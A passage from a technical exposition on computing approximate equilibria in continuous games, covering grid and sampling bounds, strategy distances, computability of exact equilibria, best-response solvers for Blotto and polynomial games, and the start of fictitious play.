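The number of points needed for a given δ depends on how steep the payoffs are. A payoff is Lipschitz with constant L in a player's choice if moving the choice by r changes the payoff by at most Lr. On the interval [-1, 1], Stein and colleagues divide the strategy set into L/ε equal pieces, rounded up, and use their midpoints. Every choice is then within ε/L of a midpoint, which is close enough for the proof.

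In the polynomial game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y, the Lipschitz constants are 11 for the maximiser and 10 for the minimiser. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives 1,100 and 1,000 points. But a 17-point grid, with step 1/8, had an exploitability of only 0.008. The formula uses the steepest slope everywhere, whereas the payoff is flat at the top of the maximiser's parabola, so missing the best choice by r lowers the payoff by only about 2r².

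In a two-player separable game, a finer grid does not require larger supports, because the rank bound also holds for the grid game. The algorithm of Stein and colleagues tries every pair of supports within that bound and solves a linear program for each. For a fixed rank, its running time is polynomial in 1/ε. With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear, so the method does not apply.

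If each player chooses d numbers from [-1, 1], and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a grid of cube midpoints needs about (L/ε)^d points to come within ε/L of every strategy. No other arrangement uses fewer, because each point covers a cube with side 2ε/L, and these cubes must fill a cube with side 2. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten dimensions require ten billion points. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, call discretisation especially problematic in high-dimensional spaces, and give the example of a game in which one player's strategy is a neural network that generates images.

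### Sampling from an equilibrium

Players choose their strategies from the grid, and deviations are tested at every grid point, but the mixture itself can use far fewer points.

Take a finite zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the maximiser has m options. Let q be an optimal strategy for the minimiser, and let v be the value. Draw k pure strategies at random from q, and let the minimiser choose each of them with probability 1/k, counting repeats. Against any fixed option of the maximiser, the expected payoff is the average of k independent draws, whose mean is at most v. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds v + ε with probability at most e^(-2kε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the m options is at most

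m · e^(-2kε²),

which is below 1 if k is larger than ln m/(2ε²). Some set of k draws therefore holds the maximiser to v + ε against all m options at once. For a million options and ε = 0.1, 691 draws are enough, and squaring the number of options only doubles this figure.

Ingo Althöfer found this result in 1994, and Richard Lipton and Neal Young found it independently the same year. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) restates it with explicit constants. The proof uses random draws only to show that a good mixture exists, and *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding one.

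In a continuous game the maximiser has infinitely many options, so we combine the two arguments. We draw the k points from an optimal strategy of the full game and test them against a grid for the opponent. With payoffs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a target exploitability of 0.1, each player's mixture may fall short of the value by 0.05. We can allow 0.01 of this for the grid, which then has 100^d points, and 0.04 for the sampling. The required number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points, and so in proportion to d.

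| Dimensions | Points in the grid proof | Points in the sampling proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 1,440 |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 14,400 |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 144,000 |

The grid is better in one dimension, but in ten or more dimensions only the sampled mixture would fit in a computer's memory. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) applies the same combination to a game between neural networks, one generating images and the other trying to distinguish them from real ones. The number of generators needed for an approximate equilibrium is proportional to the number of parameters in a network, up to logarithmic factors.

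If the game is not zero-sum, the two players' samples have to be considered together, since each player's gain from deviating depends on both. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, sample from both players' equilibrium strategies and bound the probability that either player's payoff, or the payoff of any deviation, changes too much. With n options per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, some pair of samples of size 12 ln n/ε² is an ε-equilibrium and pays each player within ε of the original amount. If only the payoffs have to match, 5/ε² draws are enough for any n, because the ln n factor comes from bounding the payoff of every deviation.

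Lipton and colleagues also prove a version for more than two players, in which the sample size grows roughly with the square of the number of players. *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2013) lowers this to (8/ε²)(N - 1)(ln N + ln m) pure strategies per player, for N players with m pure strategies each. The proof replaces each player with a population of k players who face the average behaviour of the other populations. One member can shift that average by only 1/k, so if every member draws a pure strategy from an equilibrium of the population game, there is a positive chance that all payoffs stay close to their expected values. The pure strategies drawn by each population then form the mixture for the player it replaced.

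Babichenko credits Althöfer with showing that the logarithm of m is necessary in general. A hiding game makes this plausible. A hider picks one of 20 boxes, and a seeker opens 10 of them and wins 1 if the hider is inside. The seeker has 184,756 options, and the value is 1/2. A hider who uses only 10 boxes always loses to a seeker who opens those 10, so the hider must use at least 11. If there are 2t boxes and the seeker opens t, the hider must use more than t. The seeker's number of options is below 4^t, so the hider's support must exceed the base-4 logarithm of that number.

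In other games, the number of options does not affect how large the supports must be. If every payoff is 0 or 1, the payoffs form a table with a row for each of the first player's options and a column for each of the second's. The VC dimension of the rows is the largest number of columns on which the rows contain every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. In the hiding game with 2t boxes, the VC dimension is t if the rows are the seeker's options. In a contest where x beats y if x > y, it is 1, because no x beats a higher number and loses to a lower one. According to *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), the supports needed for an ε-equilibrium grow in proportion to the VC dimensions of the rows and columns, divided by ε², whatever the size of the table.

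These theorems do not make the mixtures easy to find, because sampling from an equilibrium requires already having one. Lipton and colleagues search all pairs of samples of the required size, which takes on the order of n^(ln n) steps for a fixed ε. This is infeasible if n is the size of a fine grid in ten dimensions. Testing a candidate also requires checking every deviation, unless a best-response oracle can find the best one by optimisation.

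### Ten points on the circle

Structure can reduce the support below both counts. In the circle game, whose payoff is 1 + 2 Σ 2⁻ⁿ cos n(x - y), suppose the minimiser replaces the uniform draw from the whole circle with ten points at angles 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, chosen with equal probability. Over these points the average of cos n(x - y) is zero unless n is a multiple of 10, and then it equals cos nx. Only the terms with n = 10, 20, 30, … remain. With r = 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024, they add up to

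U(x, q) = (1 - r²)/(1 - 2r cos 10x + r²).

This is largest when x is one of the ten points, where it equals (1 + r)/(1 - r) = 1025/1023. It is smallest halfway between two of them, where it equals 1023/1025. The maximiser's ten-point mixture has the same property against every y. If both players mix over ten equally spaced points, neither can gain more than

1025/1023 - 1023/1025 ≈ 0.0039.

The exact gains depend on how the two sets of points line up. If they coincide, the payoff is 1025/1023, and the minimiser can gain the full 0.0039 by moving halfway between two points. If one set is 9° ahead of the other, each player can gain about 0.002.

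With N points the bound is about 4/2^N, so each additional point halves it. Ten points give about 0.0039, and twenty give about 0.000004. The steepest slope of this payoff is about 2.7, so the Lipschitz formula would give about 2,200 points for an exploitability of 0.0039, and the sampling bound would give millions. Ten points are enough because they cancel the nine largest terms exactly and the remaining terms are tiny, which is information about the payoff that the general bounds don't use.

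### Close in payoff, far in strategy

Strategies with low exploitability can be far from any equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and earns 0.001x. The only equilibrium is x = 1, but x = 0 is a 0.001-equilibrium, even though it is the choice furthest from 1. Peng and Peng use payoffs of this form, rx with r possibly very small, in a game with infinitely many players. Rescaling the payoffs would fix this example, but not all others. If the player chooses x from [-1, 1] and earns 1 - x²⁰, payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the only equilibrium is x = 0, but choosing x = 0.5 lowers the payoff by less than one millionth.

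The converse does hold in a continuous game if we measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one strategy into another. If the payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L in every player's choice, changing one player's strategy by a Wasserstein distance s changes expected payoffs by at most Ls. Suppose both strategies in a two-player game are within s of an equilibrium. Then the payoff of any deviation is within Ls of its payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and each player's current payoff is within 2Ls of their equilibrium payoff, so the exploitability is at most 3Ls.

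In any fixed continuous game, the ε-equilibria approach the set of exact equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Otherwise, some sequence of ε-equilibria with ε tending to zero would stay at least a fixed distance from that set. By compactness, a subsequence would converge weakly to an equilibrium at least that far from the set, which is a contradiction. This argument gives no rate of convergence, which can be slow, as with the payoff 1 - x²⁰. Higher powers make it slower.

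### Wasserstein and total variation distance

The total variation distance ignores how far apart points are. The ten-point mixture on the circle is at total variation distance 1 from the uniform distribution, the maximum, because the uniform distribution gives those ten points probability 0. The Wasserstein distance between them is only 9°, or 0.157 radians, which is how far probability has to move on average.

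The grid strategies for the polynomial game show the same contrast. The maximiser's equilibrium choice is 0.2. On the grids with steps 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the maximiser's mixtures are at Wasserstein distances 0.24, 0.08 and 0.06 from it, but their total variation distance from it is always 1. The minimiser uses only 1 and -1 throughout, so any probability that moves travels a distance of 2, and the Wasserstein distance is twice the total variation distance.

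Kroupa and Votroubek give the general relation for finite supports. Let a be the smallest distance between two different points in the combined supports, and b the largest. Then

a · (total variation) ≤ Wasserstein ≤ b · (total variation).

On a fixed finite set of points, the same sequences therefore converge under both measures. When an algorithm keeps adding points, a can shrink to zero, and the left-hand inequality no longer gives a useful bound. For this reason, Kroupa and Votroubek prove that their algorithm converges in the Wasserstein distance. They also note that, for finite supports, this distance can be computed by solving a linear program whose variables are the amounts of probability to move between each pair of points.

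If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, strategies at total variation distance t differ in expected payoff by at most t, even when the payoffs have jumps. The Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee for payoffs with jumps. In a contest where the higher number wins, for example, moving from just below the opponent's number to just above it changes the strategy very little in Wasserstein distance but turns a loss into a win.

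### Can a program compute an exact equilibrium?

Approximate and exact equilibria also differ in what a computer can find, even with unlimited time. Peng and Peng proved a precise version of this in November 2026 using reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that determines which axioms a theorem needs. Researchers start from a weak axiom system, RCA₀, which roughly guarantees the existence of only those infinite objects that a program can compute from the given data. They then look for the axiom that, added to RCA₀, is exactly strong enough to prove the theorem.

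For the existence of equilibria in continuous games, that axiom is weak König's lemma. A tree here is a set of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that also contains every beginning of each of its sequences. Each sequence can branch into two longer ones, by adding a 0 or a 1. The lemma states that every infinite tree contains an infinite path, which is an endless sequence whose finite beginnings all belong to the tree. Following such a path requires choosing, at each branching, a side that continues forever, and checking finitely many sequences cannot confirm that a side does. Some infinite trees have no computable path, even though a program can decide whether any given finite sequence belongs to the tree.

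Peng and Peng turn any such tree into a game with one player. The player chooses an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and loses 2⁻ᵐ for every length m at which the first m digits are not in the tree. The strategy set is compact, and the payoff is continuous because digits far along the sequence have little effect on it.

An approximate equilibrium is easy to find. A program can search the tree for a sequence of length N and continue it with zeros, for a total penalty of at most 2⁻ᴺ. Since penalties can be arbitrarily small, an exact equilibrium must have penalty 0, so it puts all its probability on infinite paths through the tree. A program that could compute the equilibrium's probabilities could therefore compute a path, one digit at a time. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each step at least one of the two possible next digits keeps at least half the probability of the sequence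 so far. Estimating both probabilities closely enough identifies a digit that keeps the probability positive, and any initial sequence with positive probability must belong to the tree. If the tree has no computable path, the game has no computable equilibrium.

The problem is still hard when the payoffs are smooth. Peng and Peng prove the same equivalence for symmetric zero-sum games on the unit square whose payoffs are everywhere-convergent power series with rational coefficients.

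Peng and Peng also prove that weak König's lemma is enough. The grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem appears to need more, because it selects a weakly convergent subsequence. The principle that such a subsequence always exists is equivalent to a stronger axiom, which could settle whether any given program ever stops. Peng and Peng avoid this step by defining an equilibrium with an infinite list of conditions. For any finite number of these conditions, a finite game gives a strategy profile that satisfies them, and compactness then gives a profile that satisfies them all.

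RCA₀ alone proves that every continuous game with finitely many players has an ε-equilibrium with finite support and rational probabilities. The proof describes a program that chooses a grid on which moving to the nearest point lowers a player's payoff by at most ε/4, and rounds each payoff to a rational number within ε/8. The program then goes through the rational mixed profiles on the grid until it finds one with exploitability below ε/4 in the rounded game. This search ends because the rounded game has an equilibrium, and rational profiles close enough to it have exploitability below ε/4. Rounding adds at most ε/4 to the gain from a deviation and the grid adds at most another ε/4, so the total stays below ε.

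So no program can take an arbitrary continuous game and compute an exact equilibrium, even in the sense of giving its probabilities to whatever accuracy we request. In general, a program can guarantee a small exploitability but not a small distance to an equilibrium.

Many particular games are not subject to this limit. Polynomial games on intervals, with rational coefficients and endpoints, have finitely supported equilibria whose points and probabilities solve polynomial equations, so a program can compute one. If a game, such as the circle game, is known to have only one equilibrium, a program can also compute it by ruling out regions of strategy profiles where exploitability is positive until only a small region remains.

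The result also does not show that an ε-equilibrium can be found quickly. The search always ends, but it goes through mixtures on a grid that may have (L/ε)^d points or more, so a practical algorithm has to find the few useful points without listing the rest.

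## Finding a best response with an optimisation solver

Suppose the opponent mixes over the stored pure strategies y₁, …, yₖ with probabilities q₁, …, qₖ. A best response maximises

U(x, q) = q₁u(x, y₁) + … + qₖu(x, yₖ)

over x. The stored strategies and their probabilities are fixed numbers, so the only unknowns are the player's own choices, and this is an ordinary optimisation problem. With more than two players, the sum runs over every combination of the opponents' stored strategies.

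The difficulty of finding a best response depends on the shape of the payoff. If u(x, y) is concave in x for every y, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, then the average is concave too, and every local maximum is a global one. If the payoff merely has a single peak in x for every y, the average can have several. For example, the payoff 1/(1 + 100(x - y)²) on [0, 1] has one peak, at x = y. If the opponent plays 0.2 with probability 0.45 and 0.8 with probability 0.55, the average has a peak of about 0.46 near x = 0.2 and another of about 0.56 near x = 0.8. A solver that starts at x = 0 and only moves uphill stops at the lower one. Each stored strategy can add a peak, so best-response problems are usually non-convex, and a solver needs some way to rule out better choices elsewhere.

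### Blotto with a winning margin

Ganzfried studies a Blotto game in which only the second player knows where the valuable battlefields are. The rules are as follows.

- Each battlefield has a value and lies in one of several numbered slots. An outcome o fixes which battlefield is in which slot, and occurs with probability p(o).
- Player 1 divides a budget B₁ over the slots without knowing the outcome. Player 2 divides a budget B₂ after seeing it, so a pure strategy for player 2 is one allocation for each outcome.
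- Player 1 wins a slot by committing at least δ more than player 2. Player 2 wins it by committing at least as much as player 1. The winner gains the battlefield's value and the loser loses it. If player 1 is ahead by less than δ, neither gets anything.

The margin δ is needed because solvers cannot handle strict inequalities such as x > y. In the test case the battlefields are worth 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the budgets are 10 and 7, and δ is 0.0001. Each battlefield appears in a different slot in each of three equally likely outcomes.

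Suppose player 1 faces T stored strategies with equal probability, and Yₜₒ𝑞 is the amount that strategy t puts on slot q under outcome o. Let vₒ𝑞 be the value of the battlefield in that slot. The program chooses an amount X𝑞 for each slot and a binary variable bₜₒ𝑞, which is 0 or 1, for each stored amount:

maximise Σ p(o) · vₒ𝑞 · bₜₒ𝑞 over all t, o and q,
subject to
- bₜₒ𝑞 = 1 implies X𝑞 ≥ Yₜₒ𝑞 + δ,
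- the X𝑞 are non-negative and add up to B₁.

The first condition is an indicator constraint, which solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX accept directly. Everything else is linear, so this is a mixed-integer linear program. The program does not need a constraint that forces bₜₒ𝑞 to 1 when player 1 wins, because setting it to 1 raises the objective.

Player 2 knows the outcome and solves a separate program for each outcome. Each program requires Y𝑞 ≥ Xₜ𝑞 whenever b = 1, where Xₜ𝑞 is player 1's stored amount, and its objective is the sum of the values won.

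With M outcomes and |Q| slots, player 1's program has T × M × |Q| binary variables. After 5,000 rounds with three outcomes and three slots, it has 45,000 binary variables and three continuous ones. Player 2 solves three programs with 15,000 binary variables each. Only a small fraction of the combinations of binary values are possible, because an amount that beats one stored amount also beats every smaller one in the same slot. Player 1's payoff from each slot is therefore a step function of X𝑞, and the problem is to divide the budget among the three slots.

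With many battlefields, the problem is NP-hard even against one stored strategy, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Player 2 has to choose which battlefields to win, and winning each one takes the amount player 1 has put there. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

### What near-ties cost

The program maximises the value that player 1 wins, but the payoff is the value won minus the value lost. Let V be the total value of the battlefields, W the average value that a response wins, and D the average value of its near-ties. The value lost is V - W - D, so the payoff is

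W - (V - W - D) = 2W + D - V.

Maximising W alone ignores D, which amounts to treating a near-tie as a loss.

A small δ does not guarantee a small error. Suppose there is one outcome and two battlefields worth 0.5 each, and player 2's stored strategies are (5, 2) and (2.00015, 4.99985), with equal probability. Player 1 cannot win all four contests, because that would take 10.00005. The responses (5.0001, 4.9999) and (7, 3) win the same three contests, but the first nearly ties the fourth, for a payoff of 0.75, while the second loses it, for a payoff of 0.5. Both have W = 0.75, so the solver may return either.

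The error depends on how much probability the opponent puts on amounts just below the response. In Ganzfried's test case after 5,000 rounds, a near-tie with one stored amount lowers player 1's payoff by at most 0.7/(3 × 5,000), or about 0.00005. More than 600 such near-ties would be needed to change the payoff by 0.03, roughly the exploitability that Ganzfried reports for the final strategies. That many near-ties are unlikely but possible, because the smallest amount that beats a stored amount either equals it or exceeds it by exactly δ, so the players tend to copy each other's numbers.

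Solving a second program with δ set to 0 in the constraints, which counts every near-tie as a win, can bound the error. If the best value of W is W* in the original program and W₀ in the second, no response earns more than W* + W₀ - V. The response that the original program returns earns at least 2W* - V, so the error is at most W₀ - W*. In the two-battlefield example, W* is 0.75 and W₀ is 1, so the best payoff is between 0.5 and 0.75. Ganzfried does not report such a check, so the published exploitability could be slightly too low.

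Solvers also allow small violations of the constraints. Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.000001, so δ must be well above that. Even then, the solver may return an amount a millionth short of Y + δ, which the program counts as a win but the payoff rule treats as a near-tie. Anyone recomputing the payoffs has to allow for the same tolerance.

### Smoothed Blotto

Adam and colleagues remove the jumps instead. Both players divide a budget of 1 over n battlefields, and a lead of z on battlefield j earns aⱼ · l(z), where aⱼ is the battlefield's weight and

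- l(z) = -1 if z ≤ -c,
- l(z) = z/c if z is between -c and c,
- l(z) = 1 if z ≥ c.

The payoff is continuous for every c > 0, so an equilibrium exists, and as c shrinks to zero the game approaches ordinary Blotto.

To write a best response as a mixed-integer linear program, Adam and colleagues split the score into two simpler functions:

l(z) = max{(z + c)/c, 0} - max{(z - c)/c, 0} - 1.

Call the two maxima s and t. For each stored strategy and each battlefield, the program has variables s and t and maximises the average of aⱼ(s - t - 1). To make s equal to its maximum, let w = (z + c)/c, add a binary variable b, and require

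s ≥ 0, s ≥ w, s ≤ w + M₁(1 - b), s ≤ M₂b.

If w is negative, b = 1 would force s to be negative, so b must be 0 and s is 0. If w is positive, b = 0 would force s below w, so b must be 1 and s equals w. This technique is called the big-M method. The constants M₁ and M₂ only have to be large enough that each constraint has no effect when it is switched off. Since all amounts lie between 0 and 1, w lies between 1 - 1/c and 1 + 1/c, so M₁ = 1/c - 1 and M₂ = 1/c + 1 are sufficient. The constraints for t are the same with the constants swapped.

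Against k stored strategies on n battlefields, the program has 2kn binary variables, or 600 when k = 100 and n = 3. The half used for t are unnecessary, because the objective already pushes t down to the smallest value allowed by t ≥ 0 and t ≥ (z - c)/c, which is the correct one. The objective pushes s up, so s still needs its binary variables.

Small values of c make the program harder to solve because they loosen the solver's first upper bound on the payoff. The solver finds this bound by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose c = 1/16 and both players commit the same amount to a battlefield. The true score is 0, but with b = 0.5 the constraints allow s to be 8.5, for a score of 7.5. With c = 1/32 the score can reach 15.5. Adding the constraint s - t ≤ 2, which every true score satisfies, would cap the score at 1.

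### Curved payoffs

*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Duguet, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) extends mixed-integer linear programs to some curved payoffs. The players choose whole or real numbers subject to linear constraints, such as retailers who set sales quantities and a level of cybersecurity. Duguet and colleagues replace each nonlinear term that depends only on a player's own choice with a chain of straight pieces that stays within a chosen error e of it. An equilibrium of the approximate game is then a 2e-equilibrium of the original, because the approximation can overstate the payoff of the current strategy by e and understate the payoff of a deviation by e. If the solver only finds an approximate equilibrium of the approximate game, its error adds to 2e. More pieces reduce e but add variables, so they also try solving a coarse version first and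 starting a finer one from its solution. They do not approximate terms that involve several players' choices, because the opponents' variables would then enter a player's constraints.

The version of Blotto in which a lead of z earns √z needs a different formulation because the payoff is infinitely steep at a tie. Votroubek could not solve it directly with any of five solvers, including Gurobi. Votroubek then wrote the lead over each stored amount as z⁺ - z⁻, with a binary variable b that allows only z⁺ to be positive if b = 1 and only z⁻ if b = 0. Another variable r satisfies r² = z⁺ + z⁻, so r is the square root of the size of the lead. The score is (2b - 1)r, although the thesis prints the opposite sign. This gives a mixed-integer program with quadratic terms, which general solvers accept.

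### Sums of squares for polynomial payoffs

If payoffs are polynomials, the average payoff over the stored strategies is also a polynomial in x, with averaged coefficients. So the best-response problem, unlike the Blotto programs, does not grow with the number of stored strategies.

In the two-player example of Stein and colleagues, the first player earns 2xy + 3y³ - 2x³ - x - 3x²y². Against y = 0.6 this becomes

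g(x) = 0.648 + 0.2x - 1.08x² - 2x³.

On [-1, 1] the function has a local peak of about 0.656 at x = 0.076, but its highest value is 1.368, at x = -1. The following identity proves that no choice does better:

1.368 - g(x) = (1 + x) · [2(x - 0.23)² + 0.6142].

The expression in square brackets is positive, and 1 + x is not negative on the interval, so g(x) never exceeds 1.368.

A semidefinite program can find such identities by minimising γ subject to γ - g(x) = (1 + x)s₁(x) + (1 - x)s₂(x), where s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares. For this cubic, s₁ and s₂ each correspond to a 2×2 positive semidefinite matrix. For polynomials of even degree, the earlier form with 1 - x² works.

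As with whole games, finding a best response may require a sequence of increasingly large programs when a strategy has several coordinates. Votroubek explains that each program gives an upper bound on the payoff, that the bounds never get worse, and that they converge to the maximum under a mild condition on the strategy set, such as a known bound on its size. With ten coordinates, the main matrix has 66 rows if it uses products of up to two coordinates and 286 rows if it uses products of up to three. These programs are still smaller than those that solve the whole game at once because, as Kroupa and Votroubek point out, a best-response problem involves only one player's coordinates.

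The dual program gives the moments of a distribution, and the first-order moments are a candidate response. If the candidate is allowed and its payoff equals the bound, it is a best response. When there are several best responses, the solver may return a mixture of them. The candidate is then their average, which may not be a best response. A condition on the rank of the moment matrix detects such cases, and linear algebra then recovers the separate best responses.

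### Spatial branch and bound

Spatial branch and bound works for a much wider range of payoffs. The solver splits the set of choices into regions, computes an upper bound on the payoff over each region, and discards any region whose bound is below the payoff of a choice it has already found.

For example, adding the largest value that each term of the cubic g(x) takes on an interval gives a crude upper bound on g there. On [-1, 1], the bound is 0.648 + 0.2 + 0 + 2 = 2.848. Suppose the solver has tried x = -1 and found a payoff of 1.368.

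| Split at | Discarded piece | Its upper bound | Upper bound on the remaining piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0.848 | 2.648 |
| -0.5 | [-0.5, 0] | 0.898 | 2.278 |
| -0.75 | [-0.75, -0.5] | 1.122 | 1.891 |
| -0.875 | [-0.875, -0.75] | 1.230 | 1.646 |

The first split discards the local peak at 0.076. After four splits, the best response must lie between -1 and -0.875, and it earns between 1.368 and 1.646. Further splits narrow the gap between these two payoff bounds, and the solver stops when the gap falls below a threshold the user sets.

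Practical solvers use tighter bounds. They break a formula into simple operations and replace each operation with a convex region that contains it. For example, the product xyz becomes αz, with a new variable α = xy. This works for polynomials, fractions and roots. For a binary variable b, solvers split the problem into one case with b = 0 and another with b = 1. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables.

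Votroubek compared solvers on best-response problems from several games. The table gives each solver's total time for all the best responses in one run, for the game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y and for the example of Stein and colleagues.

| Method | First game (milliseconds) | Second game (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares, with the solver Mosek | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Branch and bound, Gurobi | 4.1 | 72.0 |
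| Branch and bound, Gurobi's function for one-variable polynomials | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Branch and bound, SCIP | 152.1 | 177.7 |
| Branch and bound, Couenne | 819.5 | 1,211.6 |
| Local search, Ipopt | 287.4 | 260.3 |

Both games have one variable per player, so the table does not show how the methods scale. Votroubek chose Gurobi as the default because it was fast and could handle all twelve games in the comparison, including those with non-polynomial payoffs. SCIP was the only other solver that could handle all twelve.

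Gurobi's branch and bound is closed-source and does not return a proof that others can check. Anyone can confirm that the reported choice earns the reported payoff, but they have to trust the solver that no other choice earns more. Votroubek therefore compared Gurobi's answers with those from sums of squares wherever possible.

### When the response is not the best one

Kroupa and Votroubek's proof that their algorithm returns an ε-equilibrium depends on their assumption that the oracle's response is globally optimal. The proof bounds the gain from any deviation by the gain from the oracle's response, which is valid only if no deviation has a higher payoff than that response.

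Suppose the first player in Stein and colleagues' example plays 0.076 and the second plays 0.6. A local solver that starts at x = 0 climbs to 0.076 and stops there, so the measured gain is 0, but the true gain is 1.368 - 0.656 = 0.712. An algorithm that relies on this solver would stop and report that the first player cannot improve.

For any response x′ a solver finds, U(x′, q) is at most the highest possible payoff against q, so the measured gain U(x′, q) - U(p, q) is at most the true gain. Apart from rounding, measured exploitability can therefore be too low but never too high. The same is true when the response is the best point of a grid, as in the one-dimensional games of Adam and colleagues.

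Local solvers often do well in practice. Kroupa and Votroubek use Ipopt for games without a suitable global method, and in a Blotto game with five battlefields it leads to strategies that are an equilibrium by a known theorem. But Votroubek warns that local solvers void the convergence guarantee, and found that Ipopt's best-response values matched Gurobi's to within 0.00001 in only four of the twelve games compared.

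A certified upper bound on the best-response payoff repairs the measurement. If no choice earns more than Ū against q, the player's gain is at most Ū - U(p, q), whether or not the solver has found the best response. Each of the global methods provides such a bound:

- a sum-of-squares program gives γ, even if it is too early in the sequence to be exact,
- branch and bound gives the largest bound among the remaining pieces, even if the user stops it early,
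- a piecewise-linear approximation with error e gives its own maximum plus e,
- a grid gives its highest payoff plus Lr, if the payoff has Lipschitz constant L and every choice lies within r of a grid point.

In the branch-and-bound example, the bound after four splits is 1.646, so the gain is at most 0.99. The true gain is 0.712, and more splits would tighten the bound.

In a zero-sum game both players need such a bound. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) shows that if the two best-response payoffs are certified to within ε₁ and ε₂, the sum of the two players' gains is known to within ε₁ + ε₂. It also notes that this check is needed even when the store contains all the pure strategies of some equilibrium, because the current mixture may give them the wrong probabilities. *CAP-DO* (2026), which uses a learned model to propose strategies, also requires a check over the full strategy space. It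 proves that if no payoff differs by more than d between two games, the sum of the gains for fixed strategies differs by at most 2d, so a check made for one game partly carries over to the other.

Some methods guarantee a response's quality without finding the best response. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2025) defines an ε-best response as a strategy that earns at most ε less than the best response. If every measured gain comes from an ε-best response, the true exploitability is at most ε higher than the measured one. In the paper's games, one player chooses from a huge finite set, such as the patrol routes within a distance limit, and finding an exact best response is often NP-hard. Approximation is then the only practical option, but ε is usually unknown for a learned response, so there is no known bound on how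 far the measured exploitability is below the true one.

An algorithm does not need a global solver in every round, because any response that improves on the current strategy is worth storing. *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) allows heuristics in every round except the last, when the algorithm has to confirm that no player can gain more than ε. The algorithm can therefore run a fast local solver first and call the global one only when the local solver finds no improvement.

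### Hardness beyond Blotto

Other resource games have the same difficulty as Blotto. *Competition among Parallel Contests* (2022) proves that finding a best response is NP-hard for contest designers who compete by dividing their budgets. It also adapts an approximation method for the knapsack problem to find a response whose payoff is within any chosen fraction of the best, in time polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of that fraction.

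An algorithm does not always need an exact best response. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) gives an algorithm for computing equilibria in which a mediator coordinates the players. The algorithm uses an auxiliary game between a player who proposes joint behaviour and another who looks for profitable deviations. Computing a best response for the first player is NP-hard, but the algorithm only needs a good enough response, which is easier to compute.

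A game can be hard to solve even with a perfect best-response oracle. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) constructs finite games in which computing an equilibrium remains hard for an algorithm that can look up any payoff and request exact best responses. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives algorithms for infinite games that use an oracle to find the best option against a finite list of data, which is the same task as finding a best response to stored strategies. These algorithms need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but often finish in far fewer.

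## Fictitious play with every past strategy stored

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponents' past play. George Brown devised the method at RAND. His *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) describes several related procedures, some as differential equations and some as step-by-step rules for digital computers.

Suppose the players choose x₁ and y₁ arbitrarily in round 1. Let pₜ be the maximiser's average strategy after t rounds and qₜ the minimiser's. In round t the maximiser chooses a best response xₜ to qₜ₋₁, and the average becomes

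pₜ = (1 - 1/t) · pₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · xₜ,

where xₜ stands for playing xₜ with certainty. The minimiser does the same with a best response yₜ to pₜ₋₁. The output is the pair of averages, not the last choices.

### A list instead of an average

In a finite game with n options, pₜ is a vector of n probabilities. Each round, the algorithm updates this vector and can then discard xₜ. If the player chooses from an interval, the vector would need an entry for every real number in that interval.

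Ganzfried stores the pure strategies x₁, …, xₜ and treats them as a mixture in which each has probability 1/t. In a finite game this would waste memory, because the list grows every round while the vector of probabilities stays the same size, so Ganzfried calls it "redundant" fictitious play. In an infinite game the vector would need infinitely many entries, but the list is still finite. After 5,000 rounds of the Blotto game from the previous section, the list holds 60,000 numbers, three per round for player 1 and nine per round for player 2.

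Both versions produce the same play. If pₜ₋₁ gives probability 1/(t - 1) to each of the first t - 1 choices, the formula multiplies these probabilities by (t - 1)/t, which makes them 1/t, and gives the new choice 1/t as well. The expected payoff of any reply y is therefore

U(pₜ, y) = [u(x₁, y) + … + u(xₜ, y)]/t

in both versions, so the best responses are the same too, as long as the players break ties in the same way.

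The best-response oracle also measures exploitability at no extra cost, because every round already computes best responses to the current averages.

### The first rounds of the polynomial game

In the game with payoff 5xy - 2x² - 2xy² - y on [-1, 1], let m and s be the averages of y and y² over the minimiser's past choices. The maximiser's expected payoff is (5m - 2s)x - 2x² - m, so the next choice is x = (5m - 2s)/4, or the nearest endpoint if that value lies outside the interval. The minimiser's reply depends only on the average of the maximiser's past choices, and is -1 if that average exceeds 0.2 and 1 otherwise, by the same calculation as for a single x.

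If the players start with x = 0 and y = 1, the first eight rounds are as follows.

| Round | x | y | Average x | Average y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 4 | -0.083 | -1 | 0.354 | 0 |
| 5 | -0.5 | -1 | 0.183 | -0.2 |
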